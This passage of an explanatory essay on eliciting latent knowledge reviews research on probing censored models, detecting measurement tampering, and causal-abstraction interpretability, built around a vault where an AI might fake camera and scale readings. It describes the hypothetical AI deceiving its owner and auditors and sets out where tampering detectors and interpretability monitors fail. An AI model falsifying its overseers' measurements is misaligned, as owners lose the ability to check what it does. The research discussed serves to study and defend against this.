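A direct translator is possible only if the AI's internal state contains the truth when its usual output doesn't. There is good evidence that this happens. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), Mallen and Belrose showed in 2024 that simple linear probes could recover correct answers from the activations of "quirky" models even when the models' outputs were wrong.

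In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and Tran (2026) studied models that Chinese developers had trained to censor politically sensitive subjects, rather than models built for an experiment. Qwen3 models, for example, often give false answers about the Tiananmen protests but occasionally give correct ones, so they seem to have the knowledge. Asking a censored model to judge whether its own answers were true worked nearly as well as using an uncensored model. Linear probes trained on unrelated data were an alternative that took less compute. The best methods for getting honest answers also worked on larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but none removed every false answer.

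These results show that a model can retain knowledge even when it answers falsely, but not that a reporter has learned to translate. Historians know what happened at Tiananmen, so a simulator of a well-informed person would also answer correctly. To tell translation from simulation, researchers would need a fact that the AI knows and the simulated person doesn't, and an independent way to check it.

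### Detecting tampering without translating

The owner might not need a translation. An alarm that went off whenever the screen showed a diamond for an unusual reason would protect the owner without identifying D. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes one version of this idea. Researchers collect trusted examples, then estimate whether a new output depends on the model's parameters in the same way as those examples.

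In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested many detectors of this general type. Some separated normal from abnormal cases very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. They concluded that such methods might suit low-stakes uses but would need to improve for high-stakes ones. Such detectors can also flag harmless novelties, so the owner would still need a way to find out what had happened.

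An older experiment, in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), comes closest to the vault itself. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues wrote thousands of short programs in which a "vault" is a list containing a diamond object. A protector and a robber each act on the list, and then three checks test the contents' shine, their hardness, and whether their printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one program, the protector adds a rock as hard as a diamond and rewrites the other two checks, so all three come out positive even though the robber takes the diamond.

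The detectors had 5,000 trusted examples without tampering and 20,000 others, a tenth of which had three positive checks but no diamond. These tampered examples weren't marked. One technique learned from the cases where the checks disagreed, because disagreement suggests a failed attempt at tampering. The owner gets the same clue when a scale reads 0 while the screen shows a diamond.

On these programs, four techniques beat the simple alternatives. The paper is inconsistent about how well they did. They fall well short of a detector trained on the true answers according to its text, but come close to it in its summary table. On stories about an AI that might deceive its auditors, learning from disagreements worked best but was far from perfect. No technique did much better than the simple alternatives at spotting faulty functions that pass all their tests.

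Learning from disagreements works only if some tampering fails. An owner with a screen and a scale could learn from the nights when the AI falsified only one reading, but if the AI falsified both from the start, there would be no such nights.

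## Do human-readable causal models abstract trained neural networks?

An engineer who could locate D inside the AI would not have to wait for a failed attempt at tampering. Since about 2020, researchers have looked for variables inside trained networks using tests that come directly from the theory of causal abstraction. Most of these variables, such as whether two objects match or whether an addition carries a one, are much simpler than whether a diamond is safe. The results still matter here, because a method that can't reliably find such simple variables is unlikely to find the ones that represent what people value.

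### Swapping a value between two inputs

The standard test has five steps:

1. Write an algorithm for the task as a causal model, with at least one variable between the input and the answer.
2. Choose a place where that variable might be in the network. A language model computes a long list of numbers, called an activation vector, for each token (a word or piece of a word) at each of its layers. The place is therefore a layer, a token and some part of the vector.
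3. Take two inputs, a base and a source. Run the algorithm on both, copy the variable's value from the source run into the base run, and let the algorithm finish.
4. Do the same in the network with the numbers at the chosen place.
5. Check whether the network's answer matches the algorithm's, and repeat with many pairs. The proportion that match is the IIA.

The copying is called an interchange intervention. It has an advantage over setting activations to arbitrary numbers, because the network itself produces the copied values.

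*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the test with addition. The base is 17 + 25, where the last digits carry a one, and the source is 30 + 47, where they don't. If the algorithm takes its carry from the source, it outputs 32 instead of 42. If the network also outputs 32 after the swap, that pair counts as a match.

A variable may be spread over several units, as in the earlier example of two inputs turned through 20 degrees. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use a similar network that decides whether x1 and x2 are both 1. Its hidden units are

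h1 = x1 cos 20° − x2 sin 20°, and h2 = x1 sin 20° + x2 cos 20°,

and it answers yes if h1 + h2 is more than 1.8. Suppose we guess that h1 holds x1. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), the algorithm takes x1 = 1 from the source and answers yes. In the network, copying h1 raises it from −0.34 to 0.60 while h2 stays at 0.94. The total is only 1.54, so the network answers no. If we first rotate the two units back by 20 degrees, the new coordinates equal x1 and x2, and all swaps match.

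The wrong guess fails for only this one of the sixteen possible pairs, so its IIA is 94%. In twelve of the pairs, the algorithm and the network both answer no. An IIA therefore means little until we compare it with the IIA of a wrong location.

### Learning the rotation

Distributed alignment search, which the same 2023 paper introduced, learns the rotation from examples, because nobody could find the right one by hand for a vector with thousands of numbers. The search starts with a random rotation and reserves some of the new coordinates for each variable. It then makes swaps, measures how far the network's answers are from the algorithm's, and adjusts the rotation to reduce the difference. The network's weights don't change. The unreserved coordinates hold everything else, including activity that has no effect on behaviour, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) explain in *Addressing divergent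 representations from causal interventions on neural networks*.

This search treats the algorithm's answers as correct and optimizes for matching them, so a good match is partly a result of the search itself. Scores on new pairs, and on networks that can't do the task, are more informative.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues first applied the search to the task of matching two pairs of objects. They trained networks with three hidden layers until every answer was correct, then compared three algorithms. These are the best scores in the first layer, on the pairs used for the search:

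| Variables in the algorithm | After a learned rotation | Best groups of original units |
|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Which object came first | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The match for the expected algorithm appears only after a rotation. When the researchers changed the learned rotation so that it only rearranged the original units, the score fell to 0.73, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

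They also tested whether the variable for "the first pair matches" actually encoded the two objects, leaving a later layer to compare them. A second search within the variable's coordinates found no trace of the first object's identity (0.51), so the network seems to store the relation itself.

The same check gave the opposite result for BERT, an early language model. The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another that differs by one word, such as "car" in place of "taxi". A variable for whether the first word implies the second had an IIA of 1.00 in layer 9, but the second search split it into separate records of the two words, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The equivalent in the vault would be a variable that passes every test for D but only records T and K. It would reproduce the owner's equation, mistakes included, even though the AI didn't represent a diamond.

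### Price limits in Alpaca

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, took the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt gave two price limits and an amount, and Alpaca had to say yes only if the amount was between the limits. It was right 85% of the time. The researchers extended the search so that it also learned how many coordinates each variable needs, and tried four algorithms that all solve the task:

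| Variables in the algorithm | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower limit | 0.90 | About 0.50 |
| That, and whether it is below the upper limit | 0.86 | About 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | About 0.60 |
| The pair of limits | 0.72 | About 0.60 |

The first two algorithms fit much better than the others. They are compatible, since the first handles the upper limit in the final step and the second gives it a separate variable.

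The match also held in new situations. A rotation learned with limits of $5.49 and $8.49 had an IIA of 0.95 with limits of $2.51 and $5.51. Adding irrelevant text before the instruction, or asking for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no", only lowered IIA to 0.83. On 1,000 prompts that Alpaca got wrong, IIA was still 0.71, so Alpaca may have been using the same variables there and narrowly missing the answer.

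For comparison, the researchers ran the search on the first layer of a LLaMA model with random weights (Alpaca is based on LLaMA). Some locations scored up to 69%, close to the 66% from always giving the most common answer. They even found directions that made the random model favour the words "dog" and "give". All the matches fell to 0% in the transfer tests. This is much better evidence for Alpaca's variables than the 0.90 alone, though it concerns one simple comparison in a fixed wording.

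### A common benchmark

Mueller and colleagues built a benchmark, MIB, to compare methods on the same tasks. For multiple-choice questions, their algorithm first finds the position of the right choice and then looks up its letter. To separate these two variables, they used source prompts whose correct position and letters both differed from the base prompt's. Copying the position from the source should give the base prompt's letter at that position, while copying the answer should give the source's letter.

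For facts about cities, the algorithm has variables for a city's continent, country and language. Half the test questions ask about the variable that the researchers swapped, and half ask about another, which should stay the same. The table gives the IIA of distributed alignment search in the best layer, as a percentage:

| Task | Variable | Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) | Llama 3.1 (8 billion) |
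|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about an object's colour | Position of the right choice | 93 | 91 |
| School science questions | Position of the right choice | 88 | 84 |
| Facts about cities | Continent | 85 | 83 |
| Facts about cities | Country | 67 | 64 |
| Two-digit addition | Carried one | 35 | 65 |

Mueller and colleagues judge that Gemma's result on the carried one is no better than chance and that Llama's is only a faint sign of success. Llama adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly, so it must have some way of handling carries. It may use an algorithm that has no variable for the carried one, or it may store that variable in a form that no rotation can isolate.

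Distributed alignment search did best overall, as expected, because it was the only method that used the algorithm to construct its coordinates. Sparse autoencoders, a popular method for splitting activations into features without specifying them in advance, did no better than the network's original units. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes such methods will reveal an AI's concepts in a form people can recognise. An engineer who wants to find D probably has to start with a causal model that contains it.

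*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods with nonlinear components improved substantially on the earlier scores in a later competition on the same benchmark. Some variables may well need such methods. But a flexible enough map can match the network to any algorithm that gives the same answers, so a higher score from a more flexible map isn't necessarily progress.

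### What a character believes

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) uses variables that are closer to the ones people care about. The language model reads a story in which two characters each fill a container and may not see what the other does. It then has to say what one of them believes is in a container. The main results are for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, but the paper also studies a 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

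In their algorithm, the model labels each character, container and drink by whether it came first or second. To answer a question, it uses the character and the container to find the label of the right drink, then uses that label to find the drink. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The ordinary answer is "coffee". In the source story, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, so the ordinary answer is "tea".

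If a layer holds only the label, copying that layer's activations from the source should make the model look up the first drink in the base story and answer "beer", which is neither of the ordinary answers. This happened consistently when the researchers swapped the last token's activations at any layer from 34 to 52. After layer 56, the same swap gave "tea" in all 80 cases, so the model had retrieved the drink by then. The result is unusually convincing because a search for whatever pushes the model toward the source's answer would give no reason to expect "beer".

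If the story says that one character can see the other, the model uses a similar lookup to connect that sentence to the later question. From layers 24 to 31, swapping the activations at only one end of this connection had no effect, but swapping them at both ends changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink the character had seen.

So a large model can keep track of what someone believes, and a short causal model can describe how. But that causal model differs from an ordinary reader's, which would probably have a variable for what Carla thinks is in the cup instead of labels for the order in which things appeared. Prakash and colleagues could design variables to suit the network, whereas a translator for the vault's owner has to use the owner's variables.

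### Parasite features

The successes above mostly used rotations, which seemed to protect reasonably well against spurious matches. *Parasite Features* (Sutter et al., 2026) shows how linear maps, sometimes including rotations, can produce a convincing match for a variable that the network doesn't use.

Their thought experiment begins with a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects. We add a unit that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but connect its output to nothing, so the model's behavior doesn't change. We then choose a coordinate halfway between this unit's direction and the direction that makes the next verb plural. Copying that coordinate from a sentence about a woman into one about a man changes the unit and also pushes the model toward "are". Gender therefore appears to control the verb, although the model never uses the new unit.

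A parasite feature therefore combines a direction that only detects something about the input with an unrelated direction that steers the output. A swap under a linear map has the form

h′ = h_base + [r · (h_source − h_base)] w,

where h is the activation vector, r is the direction that the map reads, and w is the direction in which it moves the state. The map can read from the detecting direction and write to the steering one. Suppose the detecting coordinate is 1 for inputs of one type and −1 for the others, and the output changes if the steering coordinate rises by 3. The map can set w to the detecting direction plus 1.5 times the steering direction. A swap between the two types then raises the steering coordinate by 2 × 1.5 = 3, while a swap within one type does nothing.

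In a rotation, r and w must be the same. If the base and source differ only in the detecting coordinate, the best choice is halfway between the two directions, and it moves the steering coordinate by only 1. Rotations are therefore safer, but they can still succeed when the two types of input are far enough apart. Sutter and colleagues prove a theorem for each class of map, with stricter conditions for rotations. Both theorems require that the inputs form two compact, well-separated groups and that no ordinary state is too close to the point where steering changes the output.

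The experiments compared rotations of the activations with maps that rotate them and then stretch or squeeze two of the new coordinates. Maps for the language model Pythia-1b were trained to pair men with singular verbs and women with plural ones. The stretching maps controlled the verb strongly and did better than rotations. In Qwen2-1.5b, the best stretching map multiplied the odds of the chosen verb form by about 17, compared with 8 for the best rotation. In GPT-2 medium, the rotation did just as well, at about 13 compared with 12 for the stretching map. For comparison, a map for genuine agreement between subject and verb in number multiplied the odds by about 74 in Pythia-1b.

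This algorithm is easy to reject because the model writes "is" after "the woman" when nobody intervenes. Addition is more worrying because the model's answers without intervention are correct. Sutter and colleagues looked again for the carried one in Llama 3.1, where Mueller and colleagues had found almost nothing with rotations. Stretching maps succeeded across many layers, so a researcher could easily have announced that the missing variable had been found.

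Three checks suggested that it hadn't:

- **Other effects.** The researchers trained maps to make the carry signal add or subtract any number n from 1 to 9, instead of 10. Every one succeeded on at least 96.6% of swaps. No sensible algorithm for addition adds 7 when there is a carry, so success with 10 is poor evidence that the model uses such a variable.
- **Removal.** Deleting the two coordinates that the map had found reduced accuracy on ordinary additions only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random pairs of coordinates left it at 99.12%, give or take 0.13.
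- **Position.** The researchers moved states to many points in the plane of these two coordinates and recorded the answers. For genuine agreement, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. For the parasites, both types of input lay in a region where the answer didn't change, and the direction separating them was at right angles to the one that changed it.

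The first check seems the most persuasive, because it uses the same signal and the same kind of map to produce effects that nobody thinks are real. The removal test is weaker, because the drop of 0.3 points is small but larger than the usual variation, and networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. Right angles are a warning sign rather than a definition, since two unrelated directions can also meet at other angles. None of this rules out that Llama has a variable for a carry, which it might represent nonlinearly.

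Testing on new inputs doesn't solve the problem either. In another experiment, Llama processed short reviews that called a film or a meal good or bad. A map was trained to make the topic control the sentiment, with entertainment standing for positive and food for negative. A swap still multiplied the odds of the intended answer by about 37 on nouns and adjectives that hadn't been used to find the map. The transfer tests that caught the random LLaMA model could miss a parasite, because a trained network does detect topics and has directions that steer sentiment.

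Sutter and colleagues extended a worry raised in 2024 by Makelov and colleagues, who described a similar illusion, in which the steering direction is inactive on ordinary inputs. Others replied that using an inactive direction doesn't by itself make a match false. Grant and colleagues distinguish between harmless departures from a network's usual states and departures that activate hidden pathways. A parasite can be harder to spot because the swap may leave the network in a state it often reaches from other inputs.

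In the vault, an AI might have one direction that detects a ringing alarm and another that controls the picture it predicts on the screen. If the alarm rings at every theft in the test cases, a map that combined the two could be mistaken for a map to D. An engineer who used it to monitor the diamond would be monitoring the alarm, and would miss a thief who cut the alarm's wire. Using it to set D to "safe" would change the picture the AI predicts, but not what the AI represents about the diamond.

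### One network, several algorithms

A parasite is one way a wrong algorithm can pass. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) asked more broadly whether a network's behaviour and internal causes determine a single explanation. They considered two strategies. One starts with an algorithm and looks for its variables in the network, as distributed alignment search does. The other isolates the part of the network that produces the behaviour and then interprets it. They showed that neither gives a unique answer. The same network can support several algorithms, and the same algorithm can have several locations, so even a perfect IIA for every variable doesn't establish which algorithm the network runs.

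In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva ask an easier question, whether two networks run the same algorithm, whatever it is. They change parts of network A that don't matter for the task, producing a variant that should still run A's algorithm. They check whether A's activations resemble the variant's more closely than network B's, allowing for linear transformations. If A and B run the same algorithm, both outcomes should be equally likely. Their score, called congruity, is 1 in that case and 0 if each network is always closer to its own variant.

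They tested this on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers is a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms for the task, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting, and made 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Networks with the same algorithm had high scores when compared with each other. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms, but only 0.01 between a sorting algorithm and a counting one.

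The method also worked fairly well on pretrained models. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models and Pythia models use different mechanisms to identify who receives something in a sentence. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but 0.13 between them. Some pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva could not explain why.

So even if two AIs behave alike, an engineer can't assume that a map to the owner's variables in one has a counterpart in the other. Congruity might help show when a map is worth carrying over, for instance from a small model to a larger one or from an AI to its retrained successor, but it doesn't show that either model contains D.

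### An algorithm for a task is not a person's world model

These experiments test whether an algorithm written by a researcher describes how a network does one narrow task. The proposal requires a person's model of the world to be an abstraction of the AI's model of the world. Both use the same theory, but success in the experiments is limited evidence that the proposal's requirement holds.

A researcher can choose the coarse model, and if the midpoint algorithm doesn't fit Alpaca, can discard it and try another. But the vault's owner can't replace D with a variable that is easier to find. Mueller and colleagues mention that a language model's concepts may not correspond to the ones people use for the same task.

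The algorithms in these tests also give the right answers, and researchers often leave out the inputs that the network gets wrong. But people's models contain errors, so a search that rewards agreement with them can rank the wrong variable highest. When the vault had only a screen, for example, the search ranked the light at the lens above the diamond.

IIA also compares only the network's answers. This works for the carried 1 in an addition problem, because it changes the sum. It doesn't work for a stranger's happiness if nothing the AI is asked to predict depends on it, because every location in the network would then pass equally well. Engineers could ask the AI about the stranger directly, but then they would have to show that it answered by translating its own model into human terms rather than by simulating what a human would say.

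Finally, the "interventions" change activations inside the network. Such a change resembles an action in the AI's model of the world only if the activation represents something in the world, such as the diamond's location. An activation for "the second drink mentioned" represents part of a text. A test of the proposal would have to show that changing the supposed diamond variable has all the consequences that moving a diamond would have in the AI's own predictions.

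### An experiment that would come closer

A more direct test could use a simulated world, where the truth is always available, and a human model that the researchers are not allowed to adjust. Roger and colleagues' programs with "vaults" already had a known truth, but their experiment tested ways to detect tampering and not maps to a person's variables. A vault with cameras, scales, guards and thieves would be enough to begin with:

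1. **Train the AI to predict.** A network sees the actions taken in the vault and predicts all the instrument readings that follow. Its training includes pictures in front of the lens and weights on the scale, but no labels for whether the diamond is there.
2. **Record the human models.** Volunteers learn about a simpler vault without tricks. They answer questions about what would happen if someone bolted the door, removed the diamond or broke the screen. The researchers write down each person's variables and equations, let the person correct them, and publish them before anyone looks inside the network.
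3. **Search on ordinary nights.** A linear search looks for all of a person's variables at once. It uses swaps between nights without tricks, and it scores every predicted reading instead of a single answer.
4. **Look for impostors.** The researchers repeat the search on an untrained network, for an invented variable such as a ghost's mood, and for absurd effects such as the diamond's absence making the scale read higher. They also delete the supposed diamond variable, which should damage the predictions that depend on the diamond.
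5. **Bring in the tricks.** The map stays fixed while the researchers test it on nights with pictures, lead weights and glass copies. They compare its value for D with the diamond's true location and with what the volunteers conclude from the instruments.
6. **Let the AI plan.** An AI chooses actions to keep D at 1 according to the map, and the simulator records how often the diamond is really safe.

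In the fifth step, a map that tracks the diamond and one that tracks the light at the lens would give the same results on ordinary nights. On most nights when a trick fooled the volunteers, the map that tracks the diamond would correctly differ from their judgments. After a theft hidden behind a picture, the map that tracks the light would match their mistaken judgment. The sixth step is harder still, because a planner's search will lead to the cases where the map fails, while a set of test nights chosen in advance would not.

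A good result would show that a person's mistaken model can still lead to the right variable in an AI with a more accurate model. It would not show that the method works for happiness, because the test relies on the diamond having a definite location, which the simulator can report and all the volunteers would accept as the right answer. The map could also fail because the network stored the diamond's location in a form that a linear search can't isolate. Researchers could check for this by training a separate probe with the true locations, which they have in a simulation, but they would not have the true answers for most of what people care about.
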